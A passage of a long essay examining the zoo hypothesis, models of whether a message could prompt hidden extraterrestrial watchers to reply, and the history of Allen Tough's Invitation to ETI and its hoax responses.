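If a single superintelligence controlled every probe and allowed no rival to grow, no agreement would be needed. N would be 1, and the chance of silence would be the chance that this one mind chose it. Neither of Forgan's studies covers this possibility. But a mind spread over the galaxy could not act as a single agent in any ordinary sense, because a question and its answer might take 100,000 years to cross it. Its local parts would have to keep the same goals for millions of years without frequent correction, and copying errors could turn one part into a defector. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could prevent that, but it would have a motive to try, and more control over its own copies than over independent species.

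### The zoo hypothesis or nothing

The most prominent recent defence of the zoo hypothesis is reluctant. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations*, reviewed the proposed explanations of the silence and concluded that only two are viable: technological civilisations are extremely rare or absent, or they are hiding from us. They call this "the Zoo Hypothesis or nothing". They reject the other explanations because civilisations must vary. If there have been many, some should have avoided self-destruction and chosen to expand, and we see no sign of any that did.

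The same variety is a reason to doubt that every civilisation would hide. In passages that Centauri Dreams quotes, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch say that independently evolved civilisations would all have to agree on the rules, and might have had to keep them for billions of years. Assuming they would is the "monocultural fallacy". They consider two possible answers to this problem, Bracewell's founder and a shorter period of enforcement. If watchers care only about technological species, the rule might have to hold for only a few thousand or a few hundred years. A shorter period would reduce the number of potential defectors, but it would not explain why nobody had settled on Earth before it began.

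This difficulty leads Crawford, writing in 2026, to favour "nothing". He suspects that one or more of the biological steps towards technology is very unlikely.

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) reaches a similar view by another route. It imagines a fixed number of places where a civilisation could live. If λ is the rate at which empty places gain civilisations divided by the rate at which occupied places lose them, then the fraction occupied settles at

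F = λ / (1 + λ)

When λ is well above 1, almost every place is occupied, and when it is far below 1, almost none is. A galaxy with a moderate number of civilisations therefore requires λ to fall in a fairly narrow range, yet nobody knows its value even to within many powers of ten. A nearly full galaxy conflicts with observation unless its inhabitants are hiding. The paper calls this explanation "highly contrived" because a single culture would have to persist across the galaxy despite the limit set by the speed of light.

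These arguments show that the first and third premises of the signalling argument conflict. The more civilisations there are, the more likely it is that one of them is watching us, but the less likely it is that all of them stay silent. The conflict disappears if one civilisation established the rule for the others or enforces it. Otherwise, the zoo hypothesis is most plausible if only one or a few civilisations are within reach of Earth.

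Other civilisations might also leave us alone without following any rule. In one simulation in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*, a dominant civilisation left a small one alive because its expansion had stalled. Its planets had used up their attempts at colonisation or had no suitable place nearby to settle. The paper presents this as support for the zoo hypothesis, but the dominant civilisation was not hiding or following a policy, so there was no agreement for a defector to break.

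### Zuckerman's objection

The astronomer Ben Zuckerman thinks the zoo hypothesis gets the order of events wrong. In *Why SETI Will Fail* (2019), he argues that any technological civilisation would soon build space telescopes able to recognise living planets. Earth has been recognisable as a living planet for roughly 2 billion years, and in that time millions of Sun-like stars have passed within a few hundred light-years of us. Curious beings at any of those stars would have come to look. Even a 1,000-year voyage is short compared with a billion-year wait for someone on Earth to build a transmitter.

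The visitors would therefore have arrived when Earth had only microbes, or fish, or dinosaurs, and they would have had no reason to hide. By the time humans appeared, the visitors' machines or settlements would have been spread around the Solar System in plain view. Zuckerman (2021), in *'Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System*, adds that the zoo hypothesis gives humans undeserved importance, contrary to the Copernican principle that we should not assume our position is special.

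One possible answer is that the early visitors removed their equipment. Centauri Dreams suggests that a zoo might begin only when the species inside it becomes able to detect its observers. Visitors with millions of years' notice could certainly have cleared their equipment away, but this answer requires that they wanted to and that they removed all of it.

A better reply is that visitors who wanted to study or protect a natural biosphere would avoid disturbing it, whether or not the dinosaurs could notice them. They might need only a few small probes, and would have no use for towns on Earth. This reply works well for scientists and conservationists but badly for settlers, and Zuckerman expects at least some visitors would stay. It also does little to explain an absence of large structures on the Moon or the asteroids, where building would not have disturbed any living thing.

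Wandel's *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (2022) offers material for another reply to Zuckerman, although Wandel was not answering him. If living planets are common, a civilisation with limited resources would not have sent a probe to each one. It might wait for something rarer, such as radio leakage. Our first signals that could escape the ionosphere date from the 1930s, so a probe sent in response at 20% of the speed of light could be here by now only if it came from within about 16 light-years. Wandel calculates that if the galaxy has between 10,000 and 1 million civilisations, a planet should expect its first directed message about 400 to 2,000 years after it begins using radio.

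Zuckerman and Wandel disagree mainly about how common living planets are and how much effort a curious civilisation would put into visiting one. Astronomers may eventually settle the first point. But if Wandel's explanation of the silence is right, there is probably no watcher here yet for humans to signal to.

### Testable and untestable versions

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, distinguish an untestable version of the zoo hypothesis from a testable one. In the untestable version, an advanced civilisation deliberately conceals itself. Its technology might be so far beyond ours that believers could explain away any failure to find it, which Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu compare to a faith. In the testable version, nobody is trying to hide. Probes between 1 and 10 metres across might be in the Solar System, unnoticed because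 we have not looked closely enough.

They show how a search should change our confidence. Suppose that we begin by thinking it equally likely that a region does or does not contain a probe. If we then examine a fraction f of it, in enough detail to see one, and find nothing, the probability that the region is empty becomes

P(empty) = 1 / (2 − f)

This gives a 50% probability that the region contains no probe before the search, 67% when half the region has been searched without finding one, and 100% when all of it has. A search too coarse to detect a probe leaves the probability at 50%. In 2011 Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu put it at 75% or more for Earth, at most about 65% for the Moon and about 50% for Mars. Searchers had covered a thousandth or less of the asteroid belt and the regions beyond it at the necessary resolution. The starting figure of 50% is a convention, and somebody who thinks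 probes are unlikely should start much higher.

The testable version drops the zoo hypothesis's distinctive claim, that the watchers follow a rule about contacting us. A small, distant probe could belong to a civilisation with no such rule. Finding one would show that a watcher is possible, or once was, but we would still have to work out whether it had a policy on contact.

Crawford describes a test that might work even if other civilisations are hiding. Any spacefaring civilisation produces debris, and the light of its star would push the smallest specks into interstellar space. Some would drift into the Solar System and settle in the soil of the Moon and planets, and a civilisation keeping Earth in quarantine might be unable to stop them. Finding micron-sized fragments of unusual alloys would suggest that other spacefaring civilisations had existed, but not whether any survived or was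 watching us. If careful searches found none, both a long history of spacefaring in the galaxy and a zoo run by many civilisations would be less likely. A zoo run by a single civilisation that left little debris would be much harder to rule out.

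## How a message could change the behaviour of a watcher who already knows about us

The fourth premise of the signalling argument is that telling a watcher we suspect it exists could change its behaviour, even if the message contains little it could not already have learned. A watcher close enough to follow our broadcasts would know where we are and roughly what we can build. It would probably also have come across the zoo hypothesis, which humans have discussed in public for decades.

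The message could work as a trigger or as evidence. If the watcher's rule is to answer any civilisation that addresses it, sending the message is enough, even if the watcher learns nothing from it. Otherwise the message has to change what the watcher believes about us, which is harder when it already knows a great deal.

### A rule of silence until asked

Douglas Vakoch (2005), in *Advantages of Active SETI*, suggested that other civilisations might have "a policy of not making themselves known unless explicitly asked". He was answering the argument that humans need not transmit because radio leakage already makes Earth detectable. A deliberate signal would also show that we want contact, which leakage does not.

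Vakoch (2009), in *Testing the Zoo Hypothesis through Active SETI*, applied the idea to Ball's laboratory. Watchers who want to keep Earth as a pristine laboratory would probably not reply to anything we sent. But their research protocol might require silence only while they detected just leaked signals, and "call for a response" to an intentional attempt at contact. Vakoch repeated the argument in *The Importance of Active SETI* (Cato Unbound, 2014), but there the protocol would "authorize a reply", which leaves the watchers free to stay silent. He presents both versions as imagined possibilities and gives no evidence that anyone has such a protocol.

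Humans have rules like this. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Indigenous Peoples in Voluntary Isolation and Initial Contact in the Americas* (2013) holds that contact should happen only at the initiative of the isolated peoples. The UN Human Rights Council's *Draft Guidelines on the Protection of Indigenous Peoples in Voluntary Isolation* (2009) treat any other contact as a violation of their human rights, but allow governments to monitor them permanently by aerial or satellite photography. A government that followed the guidelines would be a watcher with a conditional non-interference policy.

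Brazil's agency for Indigenous affairs, Funai, has had a policy of not initiating contact since 1987. Mongabay's *Isolated tribes at one of the last frontiers of Brazil's Amazon* (2025) describes a case in which somebody approached first. On 12 February 2025, a young man walked out of the forest into a river community because he had lost his fire. He apparently belonged to a group whose existence Funai had confirmed in 2021. According to Euronews (2025), he was carrying two logs, and a resident tried unsuccessfully to show him how to use a lighter. Funai's agents gave him food and medical help and took him back to the forest. A few days later they found him still in the area with a woman and a baby, and they spent more than a month camping near the family and helping them hunt and fish.

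Funai already knew about the group, but the approach still changed what Funai did. However, Funai also learned from the approach that the family was thin and in difficulty, and the man was not testing a theory that somebody might be hiding from him. Global Voices' *Symbol of isolated peoples’ resistance in Brazil* (2022) explains that another exception in Funai's policy lets officials go to meet isolated people who are in imminent danger from intruders such as loggers or miners, even without a request.

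The Brazilian rule is conditional because it is meant to respect the isolated people's choice, and approaching outsiders expresses a choice. A watcher with the same purpose would have the same reason to reply to a message. An experimenter would have less reason, since a reply would spoil the experiment. The subject's message has arguably spoiled it already, though the experimenter could equally want to see what the subject does when nobody answers.

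A watcher with a conditional rule would also have to decide what counts as asking. Vakoch notes that even an inexpensive beacon could be stronger than leakage, repeat uniformly and correct for the frequency shift caused by Earth's motion. An automatic monitor could recognise those features without understanding the message. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) recounts a similar idea from 1960, when Bracewell recommended pinging suspicious objects in the Solar System in case one was a probe that would then deliver its message. Only a watcher that followed the content of our broadcasts would notice de Magalhães's invitation, and it would need some way to distinguish a real invitation from the many films in which humans greet aliens.

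### Readiness as a signalling game

If no rule obliges the watcher to answer, a message has to work as evidence. Suppose that the watcher wants to contact only civilisations that are "ready", whatever it means by that. Contacting a ready civilisation brings it a gain G, and contacting an unready one a loss L. Let c be its credence, or subjective probability, that we are ready. Contact is worthwhile on average when c × G is greater than (1 − c) × L, which gives a threshold:

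c > L / (G + L)

If the loss would be nine times the gain, the watcher has to be more than 90% sure.

Let p be the watcher's credence before any message, r the probability that a ready civilisation sends one, and u the probability that an unready civilisation does. By Bayes' theorem, the credence after a message is

c = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × u)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 0.10, and that ready civilisations send a message with probability 0.5 and others with probability 0.25. The message then raises the watcher's credence to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.225), or about 0.18. The table compares this with two other possibilities.

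| Ready civilisations send | Others send | Credence after a message | Credence if no message comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

When both kinds of civilisation send equally often, the message has no effect. When the unready ones are more eager, it counts against us.

Even the favourable case in the first row changes the watcher's behaviour only if its threshold lies between 0.10 and 0.18. For the threshold to be that low, the loss from contacting an unready civilisation must be less than a quarter of the gain from contacting a ready one. That seems unlikely for a watcher that has stayed silent for fear of doing damage. To raise a watcher's probability that we are ready from 0.10 to a threshold of 0.90, we would have to send something that ready civilisations were 81 times as likely to send as unready ones.

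Vakoch thinks sending a message would count in our favour. In his Cato Unbound essay, he argues that active SETI "would signal our maturation as a species", because the senders would be considering the welfare of the recipients and of the distant descendants who might get a reply. He adds that people often talk about joining a "Galactic Club" of civilisations, but nobody has suggested that we pay our dues or even apply. In the model, this amounts to claiming that r is larger than u.

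One could also argue the opposite. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) uses game theory to argue that an advanced civilisation's best strategy is to remain undetected. If so, the ready civilisations might be the quiet ones, and a message would look like a sign of inexperience. Humans have no sample of civilisations from which to estimate r and u, but an old and well-travelled watcher might have one.

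A message also has less effect the more the watcher knows about us. The watcher's starting credence already reflects our wars, our treaties and our published arguments about whether to transmit. If it could predict from these that we would send a message, the message would hardly change its credence. In the model, a message therefore has the most influence over a watcher that knows us only slightly, such as a distant one that has detected our radio emissions but cannot interpret them.

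### Cheap talk and costly signals

Telling a watcher that we are ready is cheap talk, a message that takes almost no effort and that any kind of sender could send. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that such messages can still be informative, using the example of an employer, Rayco, and a worker, Sally. Rayco wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low, but only Sally knows which it is. If she would be bored in the undemanding job when her ability is high, and overwhelmed in the demanding one when it is low, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it either way, Rayco learns nothing from her claim to high ability.

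Which case applies to us depends on what contact does to an unready civilisation. If contact harms such a civilisation, and the civilisation knows that, it will not pretend to be ready. If contact brings better medicine and protection from disaster, every civilisation will claim to be ready. De Magalhães proposes a message explaining that our civilisation is in danger and may need help to survive. A civilisation in danger has a strong motive to claim whatever will get it an answer.

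Unlike Sally, who knows her own ability, we do not know whether we are ready in the watcher's sense, so even an honest claim to be ready would carry little information. We have a better idea of whether we want contact. Cheap talk is therefore more useful for making a request to a watcher that cares about our wishes than for persuading one that is assessing our maturity.

Fischer and Avrashi, in *Identifying optimal decision-making strategies and determining effective messaging*, propose that messages should convey similarity instead. They use games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. In their theory, a player cooperates if it thinks the other side is likely enough to make the same choice. For example, suppose a player gets 5 for betraying a partner who cooperates, 3 if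 both cooperate, 1 if both betray and 0 for cooperating alone. It should then cooperate if it thinks the probability of matching choices is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Fischer and Avrashi simulated 100,000 random two-player games with 11 levels of expected similarity on each side. Humans did best on average when the extraterrestrials were certain that both sides would choose alike and the humans put the probability at only 50%. Fischer and Avrashi recommend sending neutral patterns that suggest similarity, and leaving out human goals, biology and history. This advice is of little use if the watcher already has our history. Any sender would also gain by appearing similar, including one that intended to exploit the recipient. Fischer and Avrashi warn of this in messages that humans might receive.

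A message that is hard to send may be more convincing, but only if it is easier to send for those who have the quality it is meant to show. The economist Michael Spence gave an example in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Workers in one group are worth 1 each to an employer and workers in another are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5, and it makes neither more productive. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else. After the cost of 1.5 units, a less productive worker would be left with 0.5 and a more productive worker with 1.25, while either would have 1 without studying. Only the more productive workers therefore study, and the employer can treat education as a sign of productivity. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same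 choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

An expensive transmitter would therefore prove little, since a reckless civilisation could build one for about the same price as a civilisation that was ready. In his 2005 abstract, Vakoch argues that spending resources on a project that may benefit others more than ourselves would show that we deserve membership of the Galactic Club. But he also mentions that some effective beacons would be very cheap, which makes them weak proof of generosity.

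Persistence might be more convincing. Vakoch's 2009 plan would give each target star a date on which humans hoped to receive its first reply, timed by pulsars that both sides could observe. Annual "first reception days", perhaps on the summer solstice, would remind people to listen for answers to messages sent centuries or millennia earlier. Vakoch designed this to keep the project going, but it could also be a credible signal of stability, because a civilisation prone to collapse would find it much harder to sustain. However, the watcher would have to wait centuries for this evidence, and it might want more than stability before judging us ready, since a lasting tyranny could also keep up the tradition.

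Worldwide agreement before transmitting might be another signal that is hard to fake, since a civilisation that can settle its disputes peacefully should find it easier to reach. But the watcher could observe the agreement directly, so the transmission would add little. De Magalhães considers including a promise to respect other complex life forms, but acknowledges that much of what humans do conflicts with it. A watcher that could see our behaviour would presumably give it more weight than the promise.

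### Common knowledge and the purpose of secrecy

A message might also change the relationship between the two sides. A fact is common knowledge when both sides know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two neighbours may each realise that the other has seen them and still walk past in silence. Once one says hello, it is common knowledge that they have seen each other, and the other has to answer or be rude.

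A watcher may already know that some humans suspect it exists, but a message would tell it that they were now addressing it and hoping for an answer. Its silence would then become a response to them. De Magalhães points out that if the message asked for assistance, watchers who ignored it would be refusing to help, whereas until then they had merely not interfered. If humans later discovered them, the watchers would have to justify that refusal. De Magalhães thinks this might even affect future diplomatic relations, which a watcher might care about if it expected to deal with us eventually.

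However, the greeting puts pressure on the neighbour because both people know that the neighbour heard it. We would not know whether anybody had received our message, and a watcher could later deny having received it. Only the reply that the senders are trying to get could make the exchange common knowledge.

The astronomer Eamonn Kerins has described how two civilisations might come closer to common knowledge before either transmits. According to Physics World's *Mutual detectability will improve the search for extraterrestrial civilizations*, each could work out how strong the evidence for its own planet looks from the other planet, and compare it with the evidence it has of the other. Both would then know which side was better informed. Kerins argues that the better-informed side has the greater incentive to transmit and the other should listen. By this argument, a hidden watcher should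 transmit and we should listen, because it knows about us and we know nothing about it. Vakoch advises the opposite, because older civilisations may not transmit even if they should.

A watcher that knows it is suspected may also have less reason to keep hiding, depending on why it hid. If it wanted to study people who had never thought of being watched, that became impossible long before anyone sent a message. If it wanted to spare us the shock of discovering a superior civilisation, our suspicion has done little to reduce that shock. Someone who accepts Claude's estimate of a 2% chance that a civilisation is hiding would become nearly certain on receiving a reply. People have discussed the zoo hypothesis for half a century without obvious damage to their culture, but most of them did not believe it, so this doesn't show that confirmation would be harmless. If the watcher is hiding for its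 own safety, our suspicion gives it more reason to hide, because we might start searching.

### How each motive would affect the response

The table applies this reasoning to the motives writers have proposed for silence. The responses are guesses, though each follows fairly directly from its motive.

| Motive for silence | What a message might change | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Studying an undisturbed subject | Whether the subject still counts as undisturbed | Silence, unless the protocol permits a reply |
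| Keeping our ideas original | Nothing, since a reply would still influence us | Silence |
| Protecting a young culture | The watcher's estimate of our maturity | A reply if the estimate passes the threshold, otherwise silence |
| Respecting our autonomy | Whether we have asked for contact | A reply, if the request seems to represent us |
| Preserving diversity until we make some transition | Nothing, since a message is not the transition | Silence |
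| Hiding from everyone | How likely we are to search, or to attract others | Silence or harm |
| Spying on a possible threat | How likely we are to find the spy | Silence or harm |
| None, because the watcher is indifferent | Nothing | No reaction |

A watcher has a clear reason to reply only if it stays away to protect us or to respect our autonomy. These kind motives have less support than the selfish ones, and even a kind watcher might think no message sufficient, since asking for a meeting would not make the meeting safer. At a 2019 workshop in Paris, the astrophysicist Danielle Briot argued that any meeting of two civilisations is dangerous for both, and that civilised extraterrestrials know this and will not try to communicate (EarthSky, *Scientists gather to contemplate The Great Silence*).

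A watcher that was not hostile at first could still do harm. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, discuss a "Hobbesian trap", in which contact leads to mutual distrust, which then leads to mutual destruction. They argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen, and that this may keep the two sides out of the trap.

The watcher's prior knowledge limits both the harm and the good a message could do. A watcher that follows our broadcasts has known for decades that some humans suspect it exists, so a radio invitation should do little to alarm a hostile watcher or reassure a kind one. A message is more dangerous, but also most likely to do some good, if the watcher knew less about us than the senders assumed.

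### Whether a watcher would recognise us as intelligent

At the same Paris workshop, Vakoch, then president of the organisation METI, compared humans to a zebra in a zoo. He said that if the zebra looked us in the eye and began pounding out prime numbers with its hoof, we would feel compelled to respond. He proposed that humans do the same by transmitting powerful, information-rich signals to nearby stars.

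Vakoch's zebra, which turns to its keepers and produces a sequence of prime numbers, would astonish us because no zebra has ever done this. But a watcher familiar with humans has seen us use prime numbers for a very long time, so a sequence of them would surprise it no more than an arithmetic lesson. The only new element would be that we were addressing the watcher. The comparison works better for a watcher that has noticed life on Earth but not yet our mathematics.

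Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*, go further and question whether even a superior intelligence would know that we were intelligent. They suggest that it might regard us as we regard fish, and so not recognise our buildings as artefacts, or our signals, numbers, equations and art as the work of intelligent beings. This challenges the common assumption that a more advanced mind must be able to understand ours because it contains ours as an earlier stage. They argue that human intelligence evolved to compensate for a lack of natural weapons and defences. A species that solved the same problems with other adaptations might not treat intelligence as a distinct category.

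This is a thought experiment, and Szocik and Abylkasymova acknowledge strong arguments that physical laws push all intelligences towards similar ways of solving problems. A watcher could also notice that one planet produces radio signals unlike those of its neighbours without understanding us. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) gives the more familiar comparison of primates in Africa who cannot make sense of a passenger jet overhead. But the jet's passengers could much more easily recognise the primates as animals that communicate.

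The objection is also weaker if we assume the third premise, that the watcher has a policy of not interfering with us. Szocik and Abylkasymova themselves note that the zoo hypothesis requires us to stand out from other animals. But a watcher could leave Earth alone without recognising anyone here as intelligent, which Szocik and Abylkasymova compare to the precautions human space agencies take against contaminating other worlds. Such a watcher might protect us along with mosses and beetles, and would treat our message like any other animal noise.

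### Whether a few senders can speak for humanity

Almost any message would come from a small group. According to *The Search for Technosignatures*, no policy guides or limits METI. Vakoch recounts that a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics voted three times on a proposal to call for international discussion before transmissions, and that it never won a majority. De Magalhães wants people to agree on what to send, because many competing invitations might be counterproductive. He also reports the view that universal consensus is either impossible or would represent human diversity poorly.

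A watcher that respects autonomy would have to decide whose request it had received. The UN guidelines require consent from representatives the community has chosen, so a member who does not represent the others cannot consent for them. Funai did not treat the young man's approach as an invitation from his people. It helped his family and planned to keep protecting the territory if they rejoined their relatives. A watcher with similar scruples might answer the senders privately, if it could, and leave everybody else alone.

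Small groups also weaken a message as evidence of readiness. Suppose that a civilisation contains 1,000 groups able to transmit, and that each independently does so with probability 1% if the civilisation is ready and 0.5% if it is not. The probability that at least one of them transmits is

1 − (1 − s)<sup>1,000</sup>

where s is the probability for each group. This gives 99.996% for a ready civilisation and 99.3% for an unready one. A watcher that knew only that somebody had sent a message would raise its credence from 10% to 10.06%. With a single group, or a government that spoke for everyone, the same two probabilities would raise it to 18%. The watcher could learn more by counting the senders, or by finding out whether the rest of us had agreed to the message.

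## Attempts to contact hidden watchers, and what the lack of a reply shows

People have tried to contact hidden watchers in several ways. Tough and Wang's *Communicating with ETI* mentions groups that meditate on hilltops at night to attract alien craft, and the Raelian movement's plans to build an embassy for visitors from another planet. The Invitation to ETI, which began in 1996, is much better documented, because its organisers counted the replies and tested a few of them.

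### Allen Tough's invitation

Allen Tough was a professor at the University of Toronto, known for studying how adults teach themselves. According to *About Professor Allen Tough*, on his website, he spent 1995 and early 1996 wondering how to detect an alien intelligence that had already reached Earth. In June 1996 he realised that he might not need to detect it, because he could use the World Wide Web to invite it to make contact.

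Tough's argument in *The Internet as a Gateway to ETI* (2002) has three steps. First, other civilisations are probably at least 100,000 years old, so some have probably sent out small, intelligent probes, and one has quite likely reached Earth. Second, such a probe would monitor our telecommunications, learn our main languages and discover the Web. Third, it would look up terms such as "alien probe" to find out what humans thought about it, and would come across an invitation. The first step is the weakest because it assumes that the galaxy contains other civilisations. If a probe is here, the other steps are fairly plausible, though de Magalhães doubts that it could get online.

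Tough uploaded the invitation on 21 November 1996 and submitted it to the major search engines on 9 December. About 20 people advised him at first. In October 1998 a larger group formally issued the invitation, which eventually had about 100 signatories, including a pianist and 14 members of the main international committee on SETI. Invitation to ETI's *Who We Are* explains that the signatories sign as individuals and do not represent any organisation or country.

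The text addresses the alien reader as "you" and proposes a public dialogue lasting several years. It asks for practical help with problems such as war and bad government, and suggests that the two sides might one day compose a symphony together. In 2004 H. Paul Shuch, executive director of the SETI League, a radio-astronomy group, rebuilt the website to meet accessibility standards for disabled users. According to the League's *Seeking Alien Dialog through an Accessible Web Presence* (2004), he hoped this would also help "creatures with whom we may have nothing biological in common".

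A Dutch reader later asked how an alien could find the right page. In the SETI League's *Isn't the Invitation to ETI Futile?*, Shuch replied that the reader had found it and that an extraterrestrial was presumably at least as resourceful. He added that the website would still have a worthwhile message for humans even if there were no probes.

### The replies

The published number of messages from senders claiming to be ETI rose over time. Tough's *How to Achieve Contact* gave about 30 around 2000, his 2002 article gave about 65, and Wang's *Have We Got a Message from ETI?* reported 75 in the project's first nine years. Tough's *About the Invitation to ETI*, the project's FAQ page, gives about 60. The page was last updated in May 2011, but the figure probably dates from about 2001, since it is lower than the 2002 count and the page still mentions "more than 80" signatories.

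Most of the correspondents stopped replying when Tough asked for scientific evidence. Only three went on to discuss a test or other proof by e-mail, and all three first wrote between 10 and 15 August 2001. *USA Today* had featured the website in July, which may have attracted pranksters.

On 10 August someone using the name BadlyDrawnUK claimed to be an extraterrestrial, and soon offered to prove it by shutting down all British television for one minute at 8 p.m. on 15 August. Tough expected a hoax but thought even a 1% chance that the claim was true was worth checking. He asked seven members of his group in Britain to watch, and kept the claim out of the news in case a prankster read about it and caused a blackout. Before the deadline, BadlyDrawnUK admitted to being a bored web designer in Birmingham, and no blackout occurred.

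On 15 August another correspondent asked for a mathematical test. Tough multiplied two large prime numbers, gave him the result and asked for the original two. Multiplying primes is easy, but finding them from their product becomes much harder as the numbers get longer. Tough believed that computers could factor numbers of about 80 digits, but that no machine then available could factor one of 110. The correspondent solved a problem of 40 to 50 digits within hours but not the harder one that followed. He then admitted that he was a bored programmer in New Orleans.

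A correspondent called TwelveasOne first wrote on 11 August and claimed to receive messages from ETI. Tough sent ten questions on subjects such as the aliens' home, their neighbours and the path humans should take, and thought the answers had "the ring of truth about them". But after three months TwelveasOne had provided no hard evidence, and Tough's colleagues advised him to stop writing until there was some. In July 2002 a man wrote that he was the human "channel" for the messages. According to the project's own page, all three correspondents soon stopped communicating, but Wang reports that Tough, though unconvinced, was still corresponding with TwelveasOne years later. Wang's account is probably correct, because it is more detailed and Wang managed the project.

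### The laboratory test of December 2004

The project tested one other claim in a laboratory. *Testing a Claim of Extraterrestrial Technology* (Shuch and Tough, 2007) calls the claimant Adam Adamson. He left a voicemail on 29 October 2004 and later said that he was human, but that an alien probe somehow associated with his body was emitting radio signals somewhere between 1 MHz and 1 GHz. One of the project's supporters owned an electronics business in New Jersey with a shielded room for measuring stray emissions from equipment. Adamson went there to be tested on 16 December, with two journalists present.

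The testers scanned the empty room with a sensitive receiver. With the door open they detected many outside signals, but with it closed they found nothing above 10 MHz except the receiver's own noise. They then shut Adamson inside and repeated the scan, with the same result. This receiver scanned slowly and could have missed a short burst, so they tried a much faster analyser. They also attached a sensor with a range of about a centimetre, which Adamson held near the parts of his body he thought were transmitting. Again they found nothing unusual. To check that the equipment worked, they pressed the buttons on three car keys. The keys' signals showed up immediately at 40 to 50 decibels above the noise, or at least 10,000 times its power.

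Adamson had told them beforehand that the aliens disguised their signals as noise. The engineer who ran the room answered that even a source of pure noise would have raised the background level. Adamson then pointed to occasional spikes about 10 decibels above the background. Shuch and Tough put these down to chance, but their statistical argument is weak. They say such a spike is a five-standard-deviation event with a high probability of happening at random, but in the Gaussian noise they assume, it would happen only about once in 3.5 million readings. Their experience is better evidence, since they have seen similar spikes every time they switched on this type of analyser.

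Adamson wanted several more months of tests, in a facility that cost several hundred dollars an hour. Shuch and Tough declined, and more than six months later Adamson had not responded to their findings. The SETI League (2005) announced the null result "to nobody's great surprise". The test ruled out any transmitter remotely as strong as the one in a car key. It could not rule out a signal too weak to change the noise, but Adamson could not have shown that such a signal existed.

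### An invitation by radio and television

De Magalhães would broadcast his invitation on FM radio and television, preferably at the highest UHF frequencies, because AM radio does not normally escape the ionosphere. He would leave out stations that rely on cable or satellite. Old stations in North America and Western Europe would be best, because a watcher would have been receiving regular signals from them for decades. The ionosphere blocks less of the signal in winter, just before sunrise and at high latitudes, so he favours those times and places. Many stations would repeatedly broadcast the same message on different frequencies, ideally in several languages.

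The message would invite watchers to reply on the frequencies that carried it, where the audience would notice, or in any other way they liked. De Magalhães also considers a quieter frequency, the 21-centimetre hydrogen line, but people would then have to listen for the reply at a set time. He doesn't estimate the cost but expects it to be very modest, because the transmitters already exist and could send the message when they are normally off the air. The largest task might be keeping records of the transmissions for hundreds or thousands of years.

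In his Madrid talk *Message to lurking alien civilizations*, de Magalhães (2018) put the chances of success "as low as winning the lottery" but noted that people still buy tickets. The comparison is imperfect, because a lottery has known odds and a prize that certainly exists. Three years after first presenting the idea, he was still asking for suggestions about the message, and no broadcast seems to have followed.

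The Invitation to ETI seems to be dormant. Tough became ill and handed the daily work to Shuch, who had publicly bet him that the first confirmed ETI would not be found in our Solar System. Tough died in April 2012, according to a reader's comment on Centauri Dreams. The website still carries the invitation, but the latest item on its *News Page* dates from 2007. Its *How To Contact Us* page, last updated in June 2015, gives an e-mail address for aliens, asks humans not to impersonate them and still lists Tough as founder and benefactor. A watcher could presumably still write, but it is doubtful whether anyone would check the message.

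### What would count as a reply

The project's null result means only that nobody sent a reply and proved it was genuine. If a real watcher had sent an e-mail with no evidence, Tough would have had to treat it like the hoaxes. Centauri Dreams recounts that Brin, in his open letter, half-seriously suggested that aliens might already be joining online discussions anonymously or publishing science fiction under pseudonyms. We would have no way of knowing that such aliens were communicating with us.

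A watcher could prove itself by doing something no human could. Answers that sound wise are not enough, since people and language models can write them. Factoring a large number is a better test in principle because anyone can check the answer by multiplication. But Tough's problem was too easy. Mathematicians had factored a 155-digit number in 1999, so solving a 110-digit problem in 2001 would have shown only that the correspondent had access to powerful computers. Tough had also taken his primes from public websites, where a hoaxer might have found them.

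A reader comment on Centauri Dreams proposes that scientists publicly ask any nearby ETI for a physical demonstration. The ETI would produce a flash of light at midnight, at least 63 miles directly above the SETI Institute in California, lasting less than a second and about as bright as the star Vega. Observers in different places could measure its height, and few humans could fake it. But publishing the request would also give the details to anyone with a satellite capable of faking the flash. Tough kept the British television test quiet for the same reason. It would be safer to publish a general invitation and agree on the details of a test privately with whoever answered.

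A reply on an ordinary television channel would reach a large audience but prove little by itself. In November 1977 a hoaxer in southern England replaced the sound of a television news bulletin with a speech by a supposed alien, so engineers would need to trace the signal. If radio telescopes on different continents traced it to a point in the asteroid belt where no human spacecraft was operating, a hoax would be very unlikely.

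In *Small Smart Interstellar Probes*, Tough set out a procedure, drafted in 1997, for checking a message that claims to come from an alien probe. The researcher who received the message would agree with the probe on what evidence to use. A team of experts from at least three or four countries would then examine it, perhaps with help from a professional sceptic, a magician or a computer hacker. The researcher could take part but not vote, and the team would confirm the claim only if there was virtually no doubt. Tough thought that this process might require a quick exchange of messages, and that a probe might interpret weeks of silence as hostility. He therefore objected to the SETI guidelines of the time, under which the United Nations would discuss any reply before it was sent.

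In June 1998 Tough added a note saying that much of this was probably unnecessary. An adviser had told him that having to ask for proof would be worrying, because "a truly advanced ETI will make its authenticity quite obvious without being asked". That is reasonable if the probe wants everyone to believe in it, but a more cautious probe might prefer to begin with a private conversation. The project's experience is another reason to ask, since asking took very little effort and eliminated most of the false claims.

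### Brin's claim that watchers have already refused

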